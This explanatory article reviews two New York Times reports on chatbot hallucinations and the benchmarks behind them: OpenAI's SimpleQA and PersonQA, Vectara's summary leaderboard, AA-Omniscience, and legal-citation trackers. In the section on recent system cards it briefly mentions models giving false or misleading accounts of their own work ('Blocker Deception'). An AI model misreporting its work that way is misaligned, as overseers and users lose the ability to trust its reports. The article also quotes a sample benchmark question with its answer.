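# Karen Weise and Cade Metz's New York Times articles on chatbot hallucinations

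## The two articles and the chatbot errors they describe

Karen Weise and Cade Metz are New York Times reporters who have written two articles together about chatbots that make things up. Weise covers the technology industry from Seattle, especially Amazon and Microsoft, and Metz covers artificial intelligence and other new technology from San Francisco. In *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (2023), published on 1 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they reported that chatbots commonly invent facts and that nobody could guarantee accurate answers. In *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025), published on 5 May 2025, they reported that the newest systems were better at mathematics than their predecessors but made more factual errors, with error rates as high as 79 percent on one test.

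A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Weise and Metz gave the example of a sentence that begins "The New York Times is a", where a model might predict "newspaper". To write a whole answer, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice of each word usually involves some chance, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. This basic procedure doesn't include looking up facts, so the model can produce a sentence that resembles what people write but is false.

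The industry calls a plausible but false statement by a chatbot a "hallucination". In tests where a chatbot summarises a text, the word also covers statements that the text does not support. Weise and Metz noted that some researchers consider the word a euphemism. The second article is mostly about reasoning models, which are language models that learn to work through a problem in written steps before they answer. None were available to the public when the first article appeared. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024.

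### The Times archive test

The 2023 article opens with the question of when The Times first reported on "artificial intelligence". ChatGPT answered that it was on 10 July 1956, in an article about a conference at Dartmouth College headlined "Machines Will Be Capable of Learning, Solving Problems, Scientists Predict". The Times never ran that article, but the conference did take place that summer, and historians usually treat it as the start of the field.

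Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot also got the question wrong repeatedly, and they cited articles that do not exist. Bing's answer included a realistic-looking address on the newspaper's website. According to The New York Times, it covered research on thinking machines as early as the 1930s but first used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1963.

The question was well chosen because the reporters could check the answer against a complete record, which can show that something does not exist. That is usually hard to establish. The test also showed how much truth a false answer can contain. ChatGPT's reply named a real conference, gave the right year for it, and included a headline that would have been plausible in 1956. A reader who knew a little about the history of AI would probably have found it more convincing than one who knew nothing.

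Asking again did not help much. Bard gave different answers in two chats. Conflicting answers are at least an easy warning sign, since they cannot both be right, but a chatbot can also repeat the same mistake every time.

ChatGPT Plus, the newer version that OpenAI sold for $20 a month, consistently avoided the question instead. Researchers call it an abstention when a model says it does not know or declines to answer. Weise and Metz thought the cause might be reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring answers more likely, or some other change OpenAI had made. An abstention does not give the user the right answer, 1963, but it does not give a wrong one either. How much credit a test should give for abstaining also matters for the figures in the 2025 article.

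Bard and Bing's errors are more surprising than ChatGPT's because both chatbots already used a search engine. Microsoft ran an internet search on the user's question and added the results to the text that went to the model, and Google did something similar. Giving a model retrieved text to base its answer on is called grounding, and evidently it was not enough here. A Google spokeswoman, Jennifer Rodstrom, described Bard as an experiment with "well documented limitations". The reporters also quoted a blunter internal Microsoft document, which called the new systems "built to be persuasive, not truthful".

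### Joyce, Lenin and a change of wording

For the article's second example, Weise and Metz asked ChatGPT how James Joyce and Vladimir Lenin first met. They originally introduced its reply by writing that "there is no evidence they ever did". About a month later, The New York Times changed this to "an encounter that has never been confirmed". It also changed the next sentence from "Fabrications like these are common" to one that covered "definitive statements on uncertain history" as well as fabrications. The revised text, as the change-tracking site News Sniffer recorded it, has no note about the edit.

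The correction is small, but it changes the kind of error the example illustrates. Joyce and Lenin both lived in Zurich in 1916 and 1917, so a meeting was possible. If there is no evidence for one, a chatbot that describes it has made the story up. If the meeting is only unconfirmed, the chatbot may have repeated a rumour already in print and left out the doubt, which is an error of overconfidence rather than invention.

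Calling a chatbot's answer a hallucination is itself a factual claim that needs checking. The reporters could check the archive for the 1956 article, but they had no such archive for Joyce and Lenin, and their first wording made a stronger claim than their second. Anyone who scores thousands of chatbot answers faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### The Cursor support bot

The 2025 article opens with an error by an AI bot that handled technical support for Cursor, a tool for computer programmers. In April 2025, the bot falsely told several customers that a new policy barred them from using Cursor on more than one computer. Customers complained angrily on internet message boards, and some cancelled their accounts. Some grew angrier when they found out that a bot had made up the policy.

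Michael Truell, the company's chief executive and co-founder, wrote on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy, that customers could use several machines, and that this had been "an incorrect response from a front-line A.I. support bot". Neither Truell nor the company answered The New York Times's request for comment, so the article relies on what customers and Truell had posted publicly. Truell's post establishes that the policy did not exist, but it does not explain why the bot announced one.

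This error did more damage and was harder to catch than those in the archive test. A wrong date for an old newspaper article does most people no harm, but a software company's licence terms matter to its paying customers. Those customers had no independent record to consult, and they would normally learn about such terms from the company's support desk.

Weise and Metz also mentioned milder errors by chatbots tied to search engines. A chatbot asked for a good marathon on the West Coast might suggest a race in Philadelphia. It might also state the number of households in Illinois and cite a source that does not contain that number. The number could be right, but a reader who checks the source cannot tell.

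These are all single cases, which can prove that an error happens but not how often. The archive test proved in 2023 that three widely used chatbots could invent newspaper articles, and the Cursor episode proved that a bot could invent a policy while real customers were relying on it. Estimating an error rate would require knowing how many questions the Cursor bot answered correctly in the same month, or how the three chatbots did on a hundred questions about the archive that the reporters had not picked for a story. Newspapers also select for failure, since none would report that a support bot had described a company's licence terms correctly.

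### Who relies on the answers

Both articles discuss what happens when people act on false answers. Weise and Metz wrote in 2023 that even researchers inside the technology companies worried that people would rely too heavily on chatbots for medical and legal advice. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University who studies AI, told them that people should not ask a chatbot a question unless they already know the answer.

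Taken literally, Kambhampati's rule makes a chatbot useless as a source of information, though not for drafting a letter or rewording a paragraph. A looser, more practical version would be to ask only what you can check, but the chatbot's usefulness then depends on how long checking takes. In the 2025 article, Pratik Verma, who runs Okahu, a company that helps businesses with hallucinations, complained that users spend a lot of time working out which responses are factual. Verma argued that a business that does not deal with the errors properly loses the value of systems it bought to automate its work. Okahu sells a remedy and so has an interest in describing the problem as serious. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, because a chatbot saves you no time if checking its answer takes as long as finding it yourself.

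In a paper that Weise and Metz quoted in 2023, OpenAI's researchers also warned that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful". Their concern was that people who found a chatbot reliable on subjects they knew would stop checking it on subjects they didn't. To use invented numbers, suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and its wary users catch nine errors out of ten, so they miss two. If a better chatbot gets only 5 in 100 wrong but its more trusting users catch just one error in five, they miss four. The second group is misled twice as often, although its chatbot makes a quarter as many errors.

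Axios's *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* collected some evidence from 2026 suggesting that this has happened. Checking can use up the hours that the tools save, and researchers who studied service workers in March 2026 found that the main reason workers skipped it was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that fewer hallucinations were no comfort and called the systems "plausibility engines". The article's medical evidence is more mixed. In a Yale study, first-year medical students who revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts generally maintained the quality of the notes, but the drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

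None of this evidence directly tests OpenAI's prediction. A proper test would measure how often people check answers, and how many errors they miss, as the models they use get better. The evidence does support the weaker claim that people often fail to check, and the best record of this comes from the courts.

### Invented cases in court

A judge can establish that a cited case does not exist, much as the reporters could with the 1956 article. The best-known example came seven weeks after the first article. Lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca had used ChatGPT for legal research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 on 22 June 2023,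 according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025.

The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it did not. When Willison (2025) returned to the subject, in the month of the second Times article, Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a total of about 712 by the end of that year, with some 90 percent of the decisions written in 2025. Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The most recent figure is 2,334, from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), published on 23 November.

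Charlotin includes a decision if the court found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where a party's use of AI remained unconfirmed. The database therefore omits invented citations that judges did not notice or did not write about. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) uses a looser rule, and reached 100 cases in October by counting suspected cases along with confirmed ones. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Such people are badly placed to follow Kambhampati's rule.

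The total can only go up, but the pace seems to have slowed in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. He also says hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts and that, all things considered, there are not that many cases.

These figures are not yet strong evidence of a decline, though it may be real. If they cover the whole database and go by the date of the decision, they add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. So Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases after that date, and will presumably find more from the summer and autumn of 2026, which could erase the drop from 462 to 376.

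Meanwhile, the use of AI in legal work has been growing. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. If use is rising and the number of cases is flat or falling, the risk in any one filing has probably gone down, though nobody knows how many filings people prepare with a chatbot. Hicks also notes that the mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. A clerk searching for a citation would not find those harmful arguments.

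### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a test closer to the archive test, but with more questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark it began in 2026, staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers marked the replies by hand on whether they were accurate, up to date, open about sources and uncertainty, consistent from day to day, and balanced on civic matters.

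The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none of them repeated the core falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. The faults Full Fact found were less striking than an invented newspaper article. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and they gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a chatbot clearly contradicted its earlier answers, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

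An out-of-date benefit rule is a hallucination in the broad sense, since it is plausible and false, but the chatbot did not make it up. The rule was once true and still appears on some page. This makes the error easy to miss, and someone who relies on it to claim a benefit can lose money. The inconsistency, however, is what Weise and Metz saw in Bard, although they saw it across two chats and Full Fact could follow it for seventy days.

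The chatbots did worse in a second exercise. Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, such as AI-generated images, and reported in August that multiple models had given misinformation in reply, both before and after Full Fact published its own article on the claim. Errors are to be expected when a fake is a few hours old and there is little accurate text about it to find. Errors that continued once a correct account was online are more worrying. However, Full Fact chose these subjects because people were already being fooled by them, so the results are weak evidence of how chatbots do on ordinary questions.

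### Are invented references disappearing?

The error in the archive test was a citation to something that does not exist, and researchers have now measured this kind of error many times. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for it in 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. The number of references to non-existent works rose sharply after scientists adopted language models, and a conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. These references are spread thinly over many papers, with more in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Here too, people passed on what the chatbot gave them without looking it up, and preprint moderators and journals' own checks caught only a fraction of the errors.

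Newer models may be ending the problem of invented citations. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) reran the set-ups behind 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, tried to find every work it cited, and found that 55 percent of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations, though some models still do.

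Queen and Zou put fake citations among 22 findings that had "expired", though expired errors can still occur. A finding expires when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, so fake citations, originally at 55 percent, would expire at 11 percent. Individual models can also remain well above the trend. Some related errors have only weakened, according to Queen and Zou, including errors in specialised fields and made-up names for software packages. Even so, the best current models have almost stopped producing fake references on the exact task that gave chatbots their reputation for them in 2023.

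*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, from the autumn of 2026, tested whether models could supply accurate references for biomedical passages. Of the responses from the five tested models first released in 2026, 35.3 percent were fabricated, and only 31.8 percent were correct in every detail the researchers checked.

Both findings can be right. A model writing a literature review can choose works that appeared many times in its training text, while a model asked for the source of a given passage has to find that particular source. The models in the biomedical test also had no web search, and each developer's smallest model did worst. So the answer depends on which model is used, whether it can search and how obscure the question is. The Times's 2023 question was obscure because it concerned one phrase in one newspaper's archive.

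## OpenAI's tests of answers from memory

An error rate can be measured with thousands of short questions that have known answers, but not with one obscure question about a newspaper's archive. The most striking figures in the 2025 article, including the 79 percent, come from two tests that OpenAI ran on its own models. OpenAI (2025) published the scores in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, dated 16 April 2025. A system card describes how a developer tested a new model for risks and faults. This one covers two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and compares them with the earlier o1.

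### The questions

One of the tests, SimpleQA, is public. OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write short factual questions on subjects from science to video games, according to its *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second person answered it without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. The final set has 4,326 questions. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). After a third person answered a sample of 1,000, OpenAI estimated that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty, for instance because websites disagreed about the answer.

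OpenAI also required that most of the questions had drawn a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of its earlier models. So o4-mini's 79 percent error rate is for questions that OpenAI chose partly because chatbots got them wrong, and is a poor guide to how often o4-mini was wrong in ordinary use. Weise and Metz described SimpleQA only as a test that "asks more general questions" than the other one, so readers could easily have taken its questions for typical ones.

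A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, so a reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. A reply that tells the user to look online counts as not attempted. Under these rules, ChatGPT's 1956 headline would have been marked incorrect, and ChatGPT Plus's evasions would have been marked not attempted.

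OpenAI ran its first SimpleQA tests without web browsing, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The 2025 scores presumably come from memory too, since a model that could look up a footballer's name should get far more than half of the answers right.

The other test, PersonQA, is internal to OpenAI. The company describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and Simon Willison could find no further details when the card came out. So outsiders can't check how hard the questions are, or how OpenAI grades a reply that contains one true claim and one false one.

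### The full results

The New York Times reported the error rates from the card but not the accuracy figures printed beside them. In the table below, the "correct" and "wrong" columns are OpenAI's figures, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
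| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On both tests, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also more wrong ones. The table therefore supports the article's statement that the new systems' "handle on facts has gotten shakier" if the phrase means that o3 produced more falsehoods than o1, but contradicts it if the phrase means that o3 could recall fewer facts. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 in both respects, which OpenAI expected because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

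On SimpleQA, o1 and o3 differed largely in how often they abstained. For every 100 questions, o1 abstained on nine and o3 on none. With nine more answers, o3 got two more right than o1 and seven more wrong. Among the questions each model tried to answer, the error rate rose only from 48 percent for o1 to 51 percent for o3.

The gap is larger on PersonQA. If no reply counts as both accurate and hallucinated, o1 answered 63 of every 100 questions and o3 answered 92. Of the 29 extra answers, 12 were right and 17 were wrong. The share of all questions answered wrongly doubled, from 16 to 33 percent, partly because o3 answered more of them. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose less, from 25 to 36 percent.

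This calculation assumes that OpenAI counted no reply as both right and wrong, but OpenAI has not published its scoring rules. A long reply about a person could get the main fact right and a detail wrong, and OpenAI might count it as both. If so, o3 answered fewer than 92 questions in 100, and its error rate per attempt was higher than 36 percent. o1's figures would change in the same way. SimpleQA avoids this problem because each reply gets exactly one grade.

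Even with the rules settled, which model did better would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing. With no penalty for wrong answers, o3 beats o1 on both tests. With a penalty of one point, o1 wins both, by 31 to 26 on PersonQA and by 3 to minus 2 on SimpleQA. The models tie on PersonQA when the penalty is about 0.7 points. Someone brainstorming names for a quiz might choose a lower penalty than that, but Cursor, which lost customers over one invented policy, would presumably choose a much higher one.

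### Are reasoning models to blame?

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The company called the effect "minor" on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and wrote that finding the cause would take more research. The figures are broadly consistent with this. "Minor" fairly describes the rise in the error rate per attempt on SimpleQA, but slightly understates the rise in the overall error rate from 44 to 51 percent. Chance can't explain that rise, because it would normally move a score on 4,326 questions by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. Faulty questions can't explain it either, because every model got the same ones.

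Weise and Metz went further and wrote that reasoning systems "are generating more errors, not fewer". OpenAI's table cannot show that reasoning is responsible, because all three models in it are reasoning models, including o1, which made the fewest errors. Testing whether reasoning is responsible requires a comparison with models that do not reason in steps.

In October 2024, OpenAI tested its models on SimpleQA. Its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to recognise when they could not answer correctly. It also put the same question to each model 100 times. The answers that a model repeated most often were more likely to be right, and frequency matched accuracy most closely for o1-preview. When OpenAI asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, all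 of them overstated it, but answers given with higher confidence were still more accurate. The models therefore had some information about their own reliability, and the first reasoning models were, if anything, better at acting on it.

These results are evidence against blaming reasoning itself. o3 answers questions that o1 would have declined, and the cause may be how that generation of models was trained. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokeswoman, similarly told The New York Times that hallucinations were "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models". She acknowledged the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini and said the company was working to reduce them.

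### A revised card and a disputed headline

The first version of the card had only the PersonQA scores. Willison's blog post of April 21, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), quoted the card's section on hallucinations, which did not then mention SimpleQA. OpenAI later added the SimpleQA scores and changed "the cause of this result" to "the cause of these results", but kept the card's date of April 16. The highest error rate in the section Willison quoted was 48 percent, so the 79 percent in the Times article comes from the later addition.

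The web copy of the card that OpenAI now hosts has the same table but gives the wrong publication date, 1 March 2024. OpenAI did not release any reasoning model until September of that year.

TechCrunch reported the rise before the Times did, covering the PersonQA scores in April, and by 21 April Willison was referring to "dozens of headlines" about them. He found the jump from 16 to 33 percent interesting but doubted that it justified so much coverage. His doubt was reasonable when the only evidence was one undocumented internal test. By the time Weise and Metz published, they also had results from a public test that showed a rise, and outside evidence such as o3's score on Vectara's summaries.

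In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, disputed the Times article. He argued that a reasoning model guesses repeatedly until it reaches a satisfactory answer, and hallucinates more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". This is an odd objection, because it accepts that the error rate went up and explains why.

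If by a "swing" Sanders meant a question answered, o3 did take more of them, which accounts for much of the increase. It doesn't account for all of it, because o3 also got a larger share of its answers wrong. But o3's extra answers were probably on questions that o1 had found too hard, so its error rate would be higher even if it were no worse than o1 on the same questions. If Sanders meant guesses within a single chain of reasoning, the table can't be used to test the explanation, because OpenAI scored only the final answers.

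### GPT-5-thinking-mini

Four months after the article, OpenAI showed how much abstention alone could change these numbers. Its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared o4-mini on SimpleQA with GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer small reasoning model. The newer model abstained on 52 percent of the questions and answered 26 percent wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1 percent and answered 75 percent wrong. Their accuracy was similar, at 22 percent for the newer model and 24 percent for o4-mini.

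The scores for o4-mini differ slightly from the 20 and 79 percent in the system card, so the fair comparison is within this pair. However, the card's two figures leave a remainder of 1 percent, which matches the abstention rate here. That is a good sign that the remainder in the SimpleQA table represents abstentions.

GPT-5-thinking-mini was also selective about which questions it declined. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 99 and got 24 right. If it had declined 51 more at random, it would have lost about 12 of those correct answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 51 more questions than o4-mini but got only two fewer right, so most of its abstentions evidently replaced answers that would have been wrong. OpenAI used the example to argue that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, since o4-mini scores slightly higher on that measure.

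The improvement looks smaller when only the questions each model answered are counted. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 48 of every 100 SimpleQA questions and got 26 of those wrong. Its error rate per attempt was 54 percent, well below o4-mini's 76 percent, but its answers were still wrong more often than right. Users gained a model that often declined to answer, and OpenAI achieved this within the family of models that the article had described as getting worse.

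### AA-Omniscience and the models of late 2026

OpenAI's recent system cards do not continue the series that Weise and Metz reported. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, lists only one test in the chapter on hallucinations, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has only that test under the same heading. As its title suggests, the test starts from cases where a user reported a problem, so it can indicate whether a new model repeats known mistakes but can't give an error rate for questions in general. Other parts of the cards cover false or misleading accounts of a model's own work. The September card has a section on a broken search tool, and the newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has one called "Blocker Deception".

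Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, is now the better source on recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, designed to measure both what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

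The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with 600 that it had made public. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", but the term means something different from the rate in OpenAI's card. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

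On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20 of every 100 questions correctly and 79 wrongly. Its rate is 79 percent when measured against all the questions, but 99 percent when measured against only the 80 it did not get right. By the second measure, o3 would score 100 percent, o1 83 percent and GPT-5-thinking-mini 33 percent.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent on AA-Omniscience v1.1 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, while the article's 79 percent is a share of all questions. Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, and the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68 percent. If Astra at least matched that, it would have failed to answer correctly no more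 than 32 percent of the questions, and its error rate in the article's sense would be at most about 19 percent, though on a different set of questions.

The original version of the test shows more clearly how OpenAI's models have changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, so the newer model gave fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate of 59 percent is not evidence that the models got worse again, because the questions changed in between.

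A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the original version in September was 1 percent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

The trade-off between o1 and o3 has reappeared between leading models from different companies. Shortly before GPT-6.2 came out, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68 percent, but Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a better net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, by 54 to 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as in the original version, Fable 5.1 got about 22 questions in 100 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate was 11 percent, got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Fable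 5.1 thus gave roughly nine more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones.

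## Vectara's tests of news summaries

The other error rates in the 2025 article come from Vectara, a start-up that builds AI tools for businesses. Vectara gives a model a short text, tells it to summarise only what is there, and counts the summaries that contain something the text doesn't support. This measures how accurately a model repeats facts from a text it is given, which it may be able to do even when it can't recall those facts itself. Many businesses rely on this skill and have a model answer from company documents instead of from memory.

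In late 2023, The New York Times reported, hallucination rates ranged from 3 percent for the best chatbot to 27 percent for the worst. Companies such as OpenAI and Google then lowered their rates to 1 or 2 percent. But the rate was 14.3 percent for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, and 6.8 percent for OpenAI's o3.

In Vectara's tests, a true statement can still count against a model. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. If a summary of that passage calls water odourless, that is a hallucination. Grading is simpler than in OpenAI's recall tests because the grader needs only the passage and the summary.

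### How a summary gets its score

The original test used 1,000 short texts. Many were news articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC, and others came from Wikipedia, although Weise and Metz called the texts news articles. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) put the median length at about 217 words, with a quarter of the texts at 42 words or fewer. According to Bao and colleagues, some passages mixed facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to trick a model into treating them as one person.

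Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then compares each summary with the original text and gives it a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated, and the tested model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries counted this way. One added word can be enough for a summary to count as hallucinated, and a hallucinated summary counts once whether it has one false sentence or five.

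In the original test, some models declined to summarise texts that set off their content filters, so Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) used only the 831 texts that every model had summarised. R1's 14.3 percent is about 119 flagged summaries, and o3's 6.8 percent is about 57. The test does not measure the quality of a summary, so a program that only copied sentences from the text would have a hallucination rate of zero, as Vectara acknowledges.

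### The detector changed between 2023 and 2025

The Times's range for 2023 matches Vectara's first table, published on 1 November that year, in which GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0 percent and Google's PaLM-Chat 27.2 percent. Vectara replaced the detector in 2024, and *HHEM 2.1* announced a new leaderboard based on the replacement. The 1 or 2 percent that Weise and Metz gave for the best companies comes from the new detector.

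The change moved some rates a lot. Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, rose from 8.5 percent in the 2023 table to 17.4 percent in Vectara's table of 29 April 2025, while GPT-4 fell from 3.0 to 1.8 percent, which put it in the "1 or 2 percent range". Vectara almost certainly rescored the old summaries rather than collecting new ones, because the average length of each model's summaries is the same in both tables to a tenth of a word.

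The Times's account of steady improvement up to the reasoning models is therefore only partly right. If the new detector scores every model's summaries, OpenAI's hallucination rate falls from 1.8 percent with GPT-4 to 1.2 percent with GPT-4.5, a difference of five summaries in 831. Google's falls much further, from 14.1 percent with PaLM 2 to 0.7 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Reasoning models in the April 2025 table

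The same table, dated six days before the article, includes several reasoning models that the article left out. Here are R1 and four of those models, each beside a non-reasoning model from the same company.

| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.9% | R1: 14.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-32B: 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o1: 2.4% |
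| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental): 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 1.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking: 4.5% |

The reasoning model has the higher hallucination rate in every pair, but the difference is large only for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic's pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched off and on, and the difference is about one summary. The difference is about four summaries for Google and seven for OpenAI, which could easily be due to chance.

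Length may explain part of Alibaba's jump. QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words and Qwen2.5's 68, so QwQ had far more room to add something. Length can't explain R1's jump over V3, because R1's summaries were slightly shorter.

Weise and Metz wrote that rates on this test "have risen with reasoning systems". That is true of R1 and o3, but OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, had a rate of 0.8 percent, one of the three lowest in the table, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, had 1.1 percent. A March 2025 update of V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a rate of 8.0 percent, twice that of the original V3. Something in how DeepSeek trained its models that winter probably raised the rate in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

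### "South Korean"

Vectara had investigated R1's hallucination rate, but the article doesn't mention its findings. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* is undated. It compares only models released by January 2025, so it probably appeared weeks or months before the article.

The first experiment tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. For each text, Vectara took the reasoning R1 had written before its summary, pasted it into V3's instructions, and had V3 write a summary. If the reasoning were full of invented details, V3 should have repeated some of them. Instead, V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9 to 3.3 percent. When Vectara left out R1's reasoning and just told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 percent.

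The drop to 3.3 percent amounts to only about five summaries, too few to conclude that R1's reasoning helped. But the reasoning clearly did not raise V3's rate anywhere near 14.3 percent. Either R1 adds the unsupported details when it writes the final summary, or they are already in its reasoning and V3 left them out. Both explanations suggest the problem is in how R1 writes summaries, which may still result from the training that made it a reasoning model. Vectara also suspected the training but could not say which part was responsible.

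In one example of R1's additions, the source text consists of the title "Weekly Idol" and a sentence naming the show's two hosts, the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1's summary correctly called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean television show, but the text doesn't mention South Korea, so the summary counts as hallucinated. (The text doesn't mention television either, although Vectara singled out only "South Korean".) Such an addition is a benign hallucination, a detail that is absent from the source but true or acceptable to a reader.

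To find out how common these were, Vectara randomly chose 50 texts for which the detector had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Five people then read all 100 summaries.

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Without the benign cases, R1's lead over V3 shrinks to 13 to 12. The sample can't show that R1 misleads people no more often than V3, because Vectara chose texts where the detector had flagged one model's summary but not the other's. Vectara concedes that this may have inflated the benign share of R1's hallucinations, which was 72 percent. Nobody checked the texts where the detector had flagged both summaries or neither, and those make up most of the test.

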